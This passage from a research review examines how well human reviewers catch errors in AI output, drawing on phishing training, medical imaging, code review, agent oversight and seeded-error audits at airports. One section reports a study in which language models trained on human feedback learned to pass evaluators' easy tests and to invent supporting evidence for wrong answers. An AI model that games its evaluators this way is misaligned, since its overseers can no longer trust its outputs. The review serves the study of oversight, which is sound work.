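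The hospital also tested a different sort of training in a randomised comparison. Employees in the trained groups who clicked on a test message saw a page explaining that they had fallen for a test and how to recognise such messages, while a control group saw only an ordinary error page. The trained groups then failed 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The choice of message mattered far more. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a fake notice about their Outlook password, whereas 30.8% clicked on one about vacation policy. A company that sent the vacation message in January and the password message in June would have seen far fewer failures in June, and could easily have credited its training with the drop.

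One reason for the small effect is that employees hardly looked at the material. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of all sessions. Among employees assigned an interactive exercise, those who completed it had 19% lower odds of failing later than those who didn't. Ho and colleagues see this as some evidence of real learning, because employees who completed a static page showed no such improvement. This evidence is weak, though, because finishing the interactive exercise meant answering every question, and people willing to do that may have been more careful to begin with.

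Besides counting clicks, an employer needs to know how often employees ignore genuine messages, because someone who never opens a link would pass every test but miss a good deal of legitimate work. The hospital's data don't include this measure, so they can't show whether the trained groups became better at recognising fraud or just warier of email.

### Awareness courses and practice with feedback

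The same uncertainty applies to AI literacy courses. A course that warns people that AI makes mistakes and urges them to be careful may make them more likely to object without improving their d′, the measure of how well they tell wrong outputs from right ones. Practice with feedback, by contrast, gives overseers a chance to learn what errors look like in their own line of work. They judge a series of outputs, some of them wrong, and find out after each one whether they missed an error or rejected a correct output.

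Ho and colleagues describe a study by Lain and colleagues in which employees who received phishing training improved slightly, but no more than employees who received only an email warning them of consequences if they failed again. This suggests that much of a training effect can come from the reminder alone.

The best evidence that practice helps comes from laboratory experiments on phishing. In several experiments that Ho and colleagues describe, volunteers played a role, dealt with emails and received instruction as soon as they fell for a fake one. They got better at identifying phishing, retained what they had learned for at least several days, and learned more over repeated rounds. In other laboratory studies, people sorted mixed sets of phishing and legitimate messages more accurately after ordinary awareness training. This is a stronger result than fewer clicks because accuracy also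 depends on avoiding false alarms. The content of such training can therefore work, at least for a while, but in some studies people's scores on security quizzes had fallen back to their earlier level after four or five months.

The hospital also gave immediate feedback and got 1.7 points. Its employees were busy, whereas laboratory volunteers had set time aside, up to 15 minutes in one study. The employees also got very little practice, because each received one fake message a month and saw the training only after clicking, which about 10% did in a typical test. Someone who reviews 50 AI drafts a day could get much more practice if somebody knows which drafts are wrong. Airports give screeners this kind of practice by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans and telling them what they missed.

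Feedback also has to make the error clear. Vinas, Blanco and Matute ran two online experiments with 223 physicians, which Khusainov (2026) describes for the Russian site Medical Insider. The physicians imagined treating a rare disease with an unproven drug, while an AI classified each fictional patient as more or less likely to respond. After every decision they learned whether the patient had recovered, so they could in principle have worked out that the classifications were wrong. Many kept following them, and in one experiment participants failed to notice that the drug had no effect. Learning that a patient recovered reveals little about the drug or the classification when the patient might have recovered anyway. Similarly, a benefits referee who hears only that a claimant did not appeal learns little about whether the decision was correct.

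None of these experiments gave AI overseers practice on corrected errors and then tested whether they caught more errors in new cases than an untrained group. For now, the argument that practice would help them rests mostly on evidence from phishing, where fake messages have recognisable signs. Learning to notice that a letter has been omitted from a benefits file may be harder.

### Years in the job

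Experience involves thousands of real cases, so it might be better evidence than a course that an overseer can catch errors. Dratsch and colleagues tested whether experience helps in a 2023 study that Sánchez reviews. They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a BI-RADS category, a standard grade of how suspicious the image looks. Each image came with a suggested category, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

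| Radiologists | Correct ratings with a correct suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience mattered a great deal when the AI's suggestions were wrong, but even the most experienced radiologists misjudged more than half of those images. When the suggestions were right, the most and least experienced groups differed by less than three percentage points in accuracy. A hospital that measured accuracy only on those cases would have concluded that experience hardly mattered.

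The figures do not show how often radiologists are misled in practice. The suggestions did not come from a real AI, no patient's care depended on the answers, and the suggestion was wrong in 30% of the test cases, far more often than with systems in clinical use. The study also compared how radiologists did with wrong suggestions and with correct ones, so part of each fall reflects the help that correct suggestions gave.

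In a small eye-tracking study from 2026, also in Sánchez's review, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they had the AI. A qualification based on unaided reading would therefore have overstated how well they oversaw the AI.

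Experience seems to offer some protection elsewhere too. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an online experiment with trained pathology experts, found that reliance on AI suggestions rose under time pressure, while professional experience appeared to reduce it. On this evidence, an employer could sensibly prefer the more experienced of two candidates, but it still wouldn't know how many errors that person would catch.

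### Whether using AI wears skill down

A credential also reflects past skill, which may change after an overseer starts working with AI. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), whose study Sánchez appraises, followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to point out suspicious tissue. They looked only at procedures done without the AI. In the three months before the centres introduced it, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures. In the three months after, they did so in 22.4% of 648, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

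Specialists call this figure the adenoma detection rate. Its denominator is all procedures, including those on patients who had no adenoma to find, so unlike the detection rate used for overseers, it can fall because the patients are healthier. This strengthens the main objection, which is that a change in the mix of patients, a seasonal pattern or some other trend at the centres could have produced part of the fall, even though the association remained after statistical adjustment. Procedures weren't randomly assigned to the periods before and after the AI arrived, and each period lasted only three months. Sánchez treats the result as an early signal and adds that it doesn't show whether any loss of skill would last.

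A later prospective trial, however, found no clear loss of skill among either inexperienced or experienced doctors. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* covers 5,013 colonoscopies by seven inexperienced and six experienced doctors. The inexperienced doctors found polyps in 31.9% of procedures before they had the AI and 39.5% while they had it. When they went back to working without it, their rate was 36.3%, not significantly different from where they had started. With only 13 doctors, the trial could have missed a modest loss of skill, and a recent review, *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, calls the current studies inconsistent.

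Nobody yet knows whether working with AI generally erodes the skill needed to check it. Because it might, an old test result is less reassuring, and Sánchez suggests that hospitals periodically measure how clinicians perform without AI. It is still unclear how often they would need to do this and how large a drop in performance they could detect.

### Confidence

Employers could also ask overseers how sure they are. This would work only if people were more confident when they are right to accept an output than when they are missing an error, and two studies give reason to doubt that. The caseworkers in the SNAP experiment had almost no idea how accurate their chatbot was. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) found that medical students did not appear to reliably tell when AI had improved their diagnosis and when it had made it worse, so students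 like these could sincerely report that the AI had helped when it had misled them.

In the pathology experiment *Stuck on Suggestions*, people relied on the AI more when they were more confident in a decision they had made with its help. Confidence may have made them less inclined to check, or the AI's agreement may have made them confident; the result doesn't show which. Either way, a high confidence rating on a case could mean that the overseer examined it thoroughly or that they found the suggestion convincing. Telling these apart requires comparing the ratings with the errors overseers caught.

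Participants with more general self-assurance, by contrast, seemed to depend on the AI less. If a manager asked the pathologists how sure they were of a diagnosis and how sure they were of themselves, the two sets of answers could lead to opposite conclusions about whose work needed a second look.

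## What experiments find when people review AI output

A detection-rate study gives people a set of AI outputs, some of them wrong, and counts how many of the wrong ones they catch. Each output needs a ground truth, which may come from experts, a slower laboratory test or, for a computer program, automated tests.

Researchers also control how many outputs are wrong. They can write the errors themselves, as Qazi and colleagues did in their trials with physicians, which lets them choose the number, type and position. They can also use a real system's mistakes, which are more realistic but often too few. If a system is wrong in 2% of cases, someone who reviews 20 cases will probably see no errors. Most experiments therefore contain far more errors than ordinary work.

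Finally, a test needs a comparison with unaided work, to show how many of the same cases people would have got wrong without the AI. Some researchers compare separate groups, which may differ in skill by chance. Others have the same people judge the same cases twice, some weeks apart, and hope they have forgotten the cases by then. A third approach is the two-step test that Schemmer and colleagues used, in which people answer once before seeing the AI's answer and once after.

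### Dermatology answers with citations

Chanda's team used the before-and-after method with 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw the answer of CORA, an AI assistant that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites them in its answers. The physicians judged whether each cited source supported CORA's answer and could then change their own. The errors were CORA's own, and the reported counts imply that it was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, or one in eight.

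Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. Only one of the 46 physicians did worse with CORA than without it.

Most of those decisions involved a correct CORA answer, so the average is a poor measure of how well the physicians caught errors. In the 92 decisions where CORA was wrong, they ended with the right answer 31 times, about a third. In 44 of the others, they had been wrong from the start, and in the remaining 17 they changed a right answer to a wrong one.

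When no citation seemed to support CORA's wrong answer, physicians who were initially right kept their own answer in 23 of 25 decisions (92%, 95% confidence interval 79% to 100%). When at least one citation did seem to support the wrong answer, they kept their own in only 8 of 23 (34.8%, 95% confidence interval 17% to 53%). The groups are small and the intervals are wide, but the intervals don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be pure chance.

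Whether the citations caused the difference is less clear. The researchers relied on each physician's own rating of the citations rather than assigning supportive ones at random. A physician who was already starting to agree with CORA's answer may have judged its sources more favorably, despite instructions to judge the two separately. A stronger test would show everyone the same wrong answer and vary only the sources.

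The physicians had good reason to take citations seriously. CORA was right 93% of the time when most of the physicians rating a question found a supportive citation, and 66% of the time otherwise. Someone who trusts well-supported answers will therefore do well on average, but will tend to miss errors that come with convincing sources.

### Why AI errors seemed to do less harm in pathology

Wrong advice seems to have misled doctors far less often in a trial of PulmoFoundation, an AI model that reads microscope images of lung tissue. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had eight pathologists diagnose 658 cases with and without the model, four weeks apart. Accuracy was 83.2% without it and 91.7% with it. Pathologists who were right without the model adopted its wrong diagnosis in 12 of 5,264 pairs of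 readings (0.2%), compared with 17 of 736 (2.3%) for the dermatology physicians.

Much of this tenfold gap arises because PulmoFoundation was rarely wrong. It erred in 120 (2.3%) of the assisted readings, so it had far fewer chances to mislead anyone than the dermatology AI did. When the AI was wrong, the rate of harm was 10% in pathology and 18% in dermatology.

The pathologists also had fewer correct diagnoses for the model to overturn. Their final diagnosis matched the model's error in 93 of the 120 readings. Without the model, they had been wrong in 81 of those 93 and right in the other 12. They reached the right diagnosis in just 26 of the 120 readings, or 22%, compared with a third for the dermatology physicians. Even if they had been right unaided in all 26, they would have kept a correct diagnosis in at most 26 of 38 cases, or 68%, which is close to the 65% in the dermatology study.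 The low harm figure is good news for patients, but it mainly reflects the model's accuracy and is only weak evidence that pathologists catch its mistakes.

Eight people read every case, so the 120 readings probably come from about 15 different cases, too few to estimate the detection rate precisely. Some pathologists would also have changed their diagnosis between two readings four weeks apart without any AI. The trial's figure for wrongful rejections is more reliable. PulmoFoundation was right in 97.7% of readings, and the pathologists overruled its correct predictions more than 300 times.

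The 28 pathology experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* estimated what percentage of the cells in 20 image patches were tumour cells, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimates. Wrong advice overturned a correct estimate about 7% of the time, within the 6% to 11% range found by earlier studies in other branches of medicine. A time limit did not make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

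Because the answers were percentages, an expert could also move partway towards a wrong figure, which psychologists call anchoring. In a statistical model of the final estimates, the AI's figure had nearly as much weight as the expert's own first estimate. Scoring answers only as right or wrong would miss a shift from, say, 30% to 38%, though such shifts could matter over many patients.

### How an explanation affects the check

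An explanation might make an AI's answer easier to check. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases from a short description and one or more scans. One group worked alone. The others saw GPT-4's output as a plain diagnosis, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a step-by-step account of its reasoning. The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in. Its plain diagnosis was wrong in 25% of cases, its step-by-step diagnosis in 20%, and the first diagnosis on its list in 35%.

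Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). The other two formats did not significantly improve accuracy. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors.

Their figures for wrong diagnoses support only part of that conclusion. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time when they saw the reasoning, compared with 25.0% or 30.6% in the plain format, depending on whether the brief accompanying explanation was sound. Seeing the reasoning evidently did not make them better at rejecting errors. When the diagnosis was right but the reasoning was wrong, they followed the diagnosis 94.0% of the time, slightly more often than when the reasoning was right. They may not have been checking the steps closely.

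The step-by-step format probably had an advantage over the plain format because the model was right more often when it reasoned step by step, and because radiologists followed its correct answers somewhat more readily. A regression that adjusted for the model's correctness still favoured the step-by-step format. But the format had no significant effect in cases where the model was equally right or equally wrong in every format, though this comparison leaves out cases where AI help may have mattered most.

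The ranked list misled radiologists, who adopted its first item 63% to 80% of the time when that item was wrong. In three of those seven cases, the right diagnosis was further down the list. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look like a complete set and discourage people from thinking of others. That could explain why radiologists didn't look beyond the list, but not why they preferred its first item. They may have preferred it simply because it was ranked first.

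### Which errors people catch

Medical experiments are usually too small to compare kinds of error. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 online workers in the United States check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. The researchers wrote the AI's answers, imitating mistakes that language models had made on the same material. Each person saw ten tables. The first three answers were either all correct or all wrong. Only the other seven counted, and four of those were wrong.

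| Kind of error | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Misspelt figure, such as two confused digits | 82% |
| Figure from the wrong year or emissions category | about 77% |
| Figure that breaks the rules for what counts | 31% |

The workers could catch the first two kinds by comparing the answer with the table. To catch the last kind, they had to understand the rules, which were shown at the bottom of every screen. A lack of understanding also led them to reject correct answers. Only 21% of workers accepted a correct answer that looked wrong to anyone who didn't know that companies can calculate emissions from purchased electricity in two ways. An average detection rate for this group would depend mostly on the mix of errors the researchers chose.

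Beck and colleagues also required some workers to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's. These workers rejected fewer answers than the others, missed more errors and raised fewer false alarms, but their accuracy differed little. In signal detection terms, the extra work shifted their response bias and left their discriminability about the same. Neither a bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers nor starting with three right or three wrong AI answers made a meaningful difference.

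The workers' attitudes towards AI mattered more. About 1,200 of them had completed a survey on AI and automation a week earlier. Those with less favourable views caught more errors. They also rejected more correct answers, but were more accurate overall. This result may depend on the test, because suspicion helps far more when four in seven answers are wrong than it would in ordinary work. Everyone in the experiment saw the AI's answers, so the results don't show how many errors the workers would have made alone.

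### Checking an agent's work

A person can check an emissions figure in about a minute, but an AI agent's work is harder to review because it may involve dozens of steps, any of which can go wrong. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that agents produce material faster than people can meaningfully review it, and that repeated requests for approval lead to "approval fatigue", in which people stop reading what they approve. It is a position paper, so it gives reasons to expect poor detection but does not measure it.

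*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The participants reviewed Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and keeps a record of its plan, its actions and screenshots of the pages it visited.

In one task, participants asked the agent how much a family of four would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them the agent had failed to find the youth price and made an estimate. Three participants noticed, but none of them worked out the right total.

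The researchers then tried three ways of summarising the record. Participants recognised 39% of wrong results with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between formats, which may explain some of the difference. Several participants accepted a wrong answer because the agent's procedure looked sensible; one wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". An agent can follow a sensible plan and still misread a price, and a flowchart shows the plan much more clearly than the price.

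For the last study, the researchers built a new display around the checklist and compared it with the original record. Twelve new participants judged eight results, half of them wrong, with a soft limit of five minutes for each. Overall accuracy was 73% with the original record and 77% with the new display. Judging from the published averages, participants caught 13 of 24 wrong results with each. The gain came entirely from false alarms, which fell from two to none.

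Participants found errors faster with the new display, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271. But when they missed an error, they were more confident that the result was right, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. This may be because the display's green ticks were based on the agent's own account, so participants saw a tick even when the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement. The study had so few participants that it could have missed a moderate improvement in detection, though the results show no sign of one.

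### Code review and reverted changes

Software companies have the richest records of people checking AI work. Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, which a colleague can comment on, approve or reject before it joins the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. By April 2026, pull requests per developer had roughly doubled, and the company attributed about 90% of them to AI. The researchers could trace a rise of about 50% to individual developers' use of AI, but couldn't tell how much of the remaining increase AI caused.

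The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Meanwhile, the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Yet the share of changes that developers later reverted, or undid, fell slightly.

A steady revert rate can't show that thorough review was a waste of time, or that less thorough review still catches everything important. A missed error leads to a revert only if somebody notices the fault, traces it to a particular change, and undoes that change instead of repairing it. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 changes are faulty, reviewers stop 30, and colleagues later discover and revert half of the remaining 20. In the next 1,000 changes, 50 are again faulty, but reviewers are less thorough and stop only 10. Colleagues now know the code less well, so they discover and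 revert only a quarter of the remaining 40. They revert ten changes in both periods, although reviewers missed twice as many errors in the second.

He and colleagues are cautious about the measure for similar reasons, noting that reverts and quick follow-up fixes can miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. The number of pull requests that fixed bugs also rose to 2.6 times its earlier level, compared with 1.8 times for pull requests overall. The researchers had no data to tell whether these fixes repaired old faults or new ones from AI-written code. They did find that developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These findings are reasonable evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but they don't show what proportion of errors reviewers catch.

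Some AI-written code gets no human check. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined a dataset of AI-generated pull requests from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Most received no review, and AI agents dominated the reviews that took place. *On Autopilot?* (2026) also reports that most pull requests by people working with AI closed without an explicit review.

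Review practice is stricter at organisations that develop AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the public code of 224 such organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically about eight percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared in an analysis weighted by contributor, so it may depend more on who submits AI-written code than on the code itself.

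### When training makes errors more convincing

The experiments described so far varied the people and the displays but did not try to change the AI's mistakes. Training can change which mistakes an AI makes. Developers commonly train language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate the model's answers and the training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. If raters sometimes approve wrong answers that look right, the training rewards those too.

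*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people judge the output of two models that were small even by 2024 standards. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and 35 evaluators had three minutes to judge each response. The other wrote short programs, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. The researchers compared responses from before and after RLHF without telling the evaluators which were which.

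After the training, evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more responses, though the responses were hardly more often correct. Wen and colleagues measured error detection on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. In one version of the question-answering test, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. In programming, the share of wrong programs they accepted rose by 18 percentage points. Evaluators missed more errors because the errors had become harder to see, not because the evaluators had become less able.

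In the programming test, evaluators usually checked a program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers simulated their approval by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests for a problem. The model learned to write programs that passed the evaluators' tests but failed on harder inputs. It also wrote less readable code and made fewer of the common mistakes that people look for. On the reading questions, it learned to select or invent supporting evidence for wrong answers.

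The experiment gave people little time, and today's models are much more capable and are trained differently, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But the mechanism doesn't depend on the size of the model. Whenever human approval shapes a system, the errors that survive will tend to be the ones its reviewers overlook, so a detection rate measured on last year's model could overstate how well the same reviewers catch errors in its successor.

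### Confirmation bias in oversight

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments to test the expectation that more time and outside sources help people oversee a model that knows more than they do. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The AI answered 75% of them correctly, and participants in the second experiment knew that it was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

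In the first experiment, 192 online workers answered four questions alone, discussed them with the AI and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still below the AI's 75%. The AI's original answer was wrong on one of the four questions, and 72 participants (38%) ended up with the right answer to it. In 20 of those conversations the model itself switched to the right answer, so not all of them show good oversight. In 40 others, participants drew out contradictions, pieced together useful information, or both. Drawing out contradictions would be of little use against a model that is consistently wrong.

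Half of the participants first read the AI's arguments for both possible answers. They were no more accurate overall than the other half, but did better on questions where the AI was wrong. Recchia and colleagues had not planned that comparison, so it needs repeating.

The second experiment gave 106 freelancers 48 questions over several weeks and asked them to research each one online for about 20 minutes after seeing the AI's answer. Half of them also received a list of points to investigate that the AI had written. The list did not improve accuracy. Participants who received it got 73% right, compared with 74% for the others. Research made both groups more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong.

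Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that fits existing beliefs. Participants may have confirmed some true statement in the AI's explanation and taken it as support for the conclusion. In the Lojban question, for example, a person could correctly verify the meaning of several words and become more confident in the whole translation.

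The questions were hard, and another possible explanation is that what a layperson finds online favours the wrong answer whatever the AI says. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need many people to research the same questions without seeing the AI's answer. Recchia and colleagues had only ten such people, who scored 73%, about the same as the 106 people with AI help. Two of the ten got 90% and 88% right, better than any of the 106, while two others did worse than nearly all of the 106. Seeing the AI's answers seems to have moved people's scores closer to the AI's own accuracy, which helped the weakest participants and may have held back the strongest.

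### What raises and lowers detection

The table shows what reviewers did with wrong outputs. The rows are only roughly comparable, because some measure whether reviewers rejected a wrong answer and others measure whether they ended with the right one, which is harder.

| Experiment | Share of AI outputs wrong | Result on the wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, lung pathology | 2.3% | 22% ended with the right answer |
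| Chanda and colleagues, dermatology | 12.5% | 34% ended with the right answer |
| Recchia and colleagues, first experiment | 25% | 38% ended with the right answer |
| Spitzer and colleagues, radiology | 20% to 35% | 69% to 75% rejected with a plain or reasoned answer, 20% to 37% with a ranked list |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, last study | 50% | 54% rejected |
| Beck and colleagues, emissions tables | 57% | 31% to 82% rejected, depending on the error |

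Knowledge of the task explains much of this spread. The pathologists mostly failed on cases they also got wrong alone, and the emissions workers mostly failed on the error that required them to understand the rules. More pressure to be careful would have helped neither group much. But people who know the task can still fail, as the SNAP caseworkers did on the easy questions.

People are less likely to catch an error when the output has signs of quality unrelated to that error, such as a relevant citation, a place at the top of a list, a tidy plan or a green tick. People rely on these signs because they are useful on average. The more promising aids gave people something to check the answer against, such as the argument for the opposite view or a list of the agent's assumptions, but the evidence for both comes from small or unplanned comparisons. Paying people for accuracy had no clear effect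 in either experiment that randomly assigned it.

Professionals doing their own work may be less prone to automation bias than online workers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reports that, among the studies it collected, most of those with evidence of automation bias used people who had no stake in the task or were doing something outside their normal work. Studies that gave domain experts a realistic task found weaker evidence or none. This is a reason to be careful with results from online workers, but the lung pathologists, specialists reading the kind of slide they read every day, still accepted most of the model's errors.

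These experiments can't establish whether people catch more errors when errors are common. The table might suggest that they do, but the experiments also differ in almost everything else. Only Beck and colleagues varied the error rate deliberately, and they did so for three tables. A benefits referee or a radiologist may see hundreds of correct outputs between errors, and none of these experiments kept participants working long enough to show how that affects their attention.

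## Seeded-error audits, from airport screening to AI review

Airport screeners may inspect thousands of harmless bags between real weapons. A supervisor who waited for real weapons would learn almost nothing about how well the screeners detect them, so many airports insert images of weapons into the X-ray scans. This technique, threat image projection (TIP), is a form of seeded-error audit, which tests overseers by deliberately placing known errors, called seeded errors, in their normal work. The fake emails that UC San Diego Health sent its employees worked on the same principle. An employer could test oversight of AI in the same way, by planting wrong drafts among the ones an overseer reviews each day.

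### How threat image projection works

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed four years of records from a European airport. Its X-ray machines drew on two libraries of guns, knives, bombs and other prohibited items, each with about 1,000 stored images that showed every item from four angles. The procedure had four steps:

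1. Software picked about 2.9% of passengers' bags at random and added a stored weapon to the X-ray image at a random position. The bag itself contained no weapon.
2. The screener inspected the image as usual and pressed a button on suspecting a prohibited item.
3. The software recorded a hit or a miss and told the screener at once whether it had planted an image.
4. If it had, the screener inspected the same bag again without the planted image. If the screener had raised an alarm over a bag with no planted image, staff searched the bag by hand or tested it for explosives.

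The repeat inspection protects passengers, because a planted gun could cover a real one or draw the screener's eye away from it.

A screener's score is their detection rate, the share of planted weapons they catch. EU rules require extra training for screeners who score below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise screeners based on their scores.

### How many planted images a score needs

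Some planted weapons are much easier to see than others. A gun lying flat in a half-empty bag is easier to spot than a bomb covered by other objects. A screener who happens to get several easy images will look better than an equally able colleague, and this luck evens out only over many images.

Buser and colleagues had 1,199,838 responses to planted images from 728 screeners, enough to measure how quickly chance evens out. They split each screener's responses at random into two halves, calculated a detection rate for each half, and checked how closely the two rates agreed across screeners. They repeated this 10,000 times and averaged the results. The average measures reliability, or how consistently a test separates better from worse performers. Reliability is 0 if the differences between people's scores are due entirely to chance. At 0.8, real differences account for 80% of the variation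 in scores and chance for the other 20%.

The Spearman–Brown formula, which dates from 1910, predicts how reliability grows as a test gets longer:

r₂ = k × r₁ ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × r₁]

Here r₁ is the reliability of the original test, r₂ is the reliability of the new test, and k is the new test's length divided by the original's. If a test has a reliability of 0.7, one twice as long should reach 1.4 ÷ 1.7, or about 0.82. Psychologists developed the formula for standardised tests, but its predictions closely matched the reliabilities observed at the airport, even though every planted image lands in a different bag and screeners' performance can change over six months.

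| Reliability | Recommended use | Planted images per screener (average) | First half-year | Last half-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | A first indication, or comparing groups | 125 | 93 | 189 |
| 0.8 | The minimum for decisions about one person | 214 | 159 | 324 |
| 0.9 | The ideal for decisions about one person | 481 | 357 | 728 |

The average screener saw 345 planted images every six months. In the last six-month period, more than 80% of screeners saw too few to reach a reliability of 0.8, and none saw enough to reach 0.9.

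The required number doubled over the four years because of a ceiling effect. Screeners' detection rates rose until the average reached about 90%, and with most people bunched near the top, differences between them became harder to measure. It is impossible to tell from the records whether the screeners became better at finding weapons or came to recognise the stored images, of which the airport replaced at least 10% a year. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average approaches 90%.

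These numbers come from one airport and depend on how much its screeners differed, so they are only a rough guide for AI review. Still, they suggest that grading individual overseers would be slow. If a benefits referee reviewed five AI drafts a day and one draft in 35 contained a seeded error, about the rate at the airport, the referee would take roughly four years to see 125 seeded drafts. Seeding one draft in five would shorten this to six months, but the referee would then spend a fifth of the working day on drafts with deliberate errors. Pooling results is more practical. Forty referees who each see five seeded drafts give the agency 200 responses, enough for a fair idea of the office's performance, though not of any one referee's.

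### Planted weapons and real ones

A consistent score is useful only if it is also valid, meaning that it reflects performance on the real task. Screeners might be good at spotting planted images but poor at spotting real weapons. The airport could check this because it also ran covert tests, in which it had people try to carry real prohibited items through security. Buser and colleagues compared the results of 1,184 covert tests at the X-ray positions with the same screeners' scores on planted images.

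Screeners with higher scores caught more of the real items. Each additional standard deviation in a screener's score was associated with 1.46 times the odds of passing a covert test, after adjustment for item type, test difficulty, checkpoint and machine type. Screeners detected 79% of the real items on average, so a screener who scored one standard deviation above the mean would detect about 85%, and one who scored one standard deviation below it about 72%. Mitroff and colleagues had earlier found a moderate correlation between the two kinds of test in one dataset and none in another, so the larger study considerably strengthens the case for validity.

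Screeners detected a larger share of planted weapons than of real ones, so a TIP score of 90% doesn't mean that someone will catch 90% of real weapons. TIP is better for ranking screeners and tracking whether they improve over time than for estimating their true detection rate.

One reason for the gap is that some planted images look wrong. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger had 51 screeners rate 600 planted images from a European airport. About 24% contained a visual flaw, such as a bomb that seemed to pass through the solid heel of a shoe. Screeners also often complained of implausible scenes, such as a gun on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it. Overall, 34% of the images had at least one of these problems. The figure was 65% when the software had added the weapon to loose items in a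 tray, compared with 8% for a suitcase or other bag.

In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025), the same researchers measured how much the flaws help by showing the images to 83 other screeners in a simulated task. Weapons that lay at an odd angle to everything around them were easier to find, but the researchers estimate that removing this flaw would raise the share of planted weapons missed only from 11.7% to 12.8%. The choice of bags mattered much more. The detection rate fell by about ten percentage points when the researchers left out images of simple, uncluttered luggage. Terrorists would presumably choose a cluttered bag, so putting weapons in random bags makes the test too easy even when each image looks perfect.

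The airport's scores also lacked a false-alarm rate. The software recorded only the total number of alarms on bags without a planted image, and many of those alarms were justified, for instance because a passenger had packed an oversized bottle of liquid. Buser and colleagues therefore couldn't separate the screeners' discriminability from their response bias.

Even with false-alarm data, d′ may not suit this work, because it assumes two bell curves of equal width. Buser's thesis, *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (2023), cites several studies suggesting that suspicion varies more among images with a weapon than among those without. If so, someone's d′ can change merely because they have become more willing to object. Buser recommends d_a, a related measure that allows the curves to have different widths. The same problem could well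 arise with AI drafts, since an error may be as obvious as a wrong name or as subtle as a missing letter.

### Why planting errors changes the reviewer

People miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In an experiment Wolfe and colleagues published in 2005, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. The effect was larger in a baggage-screening game, where players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

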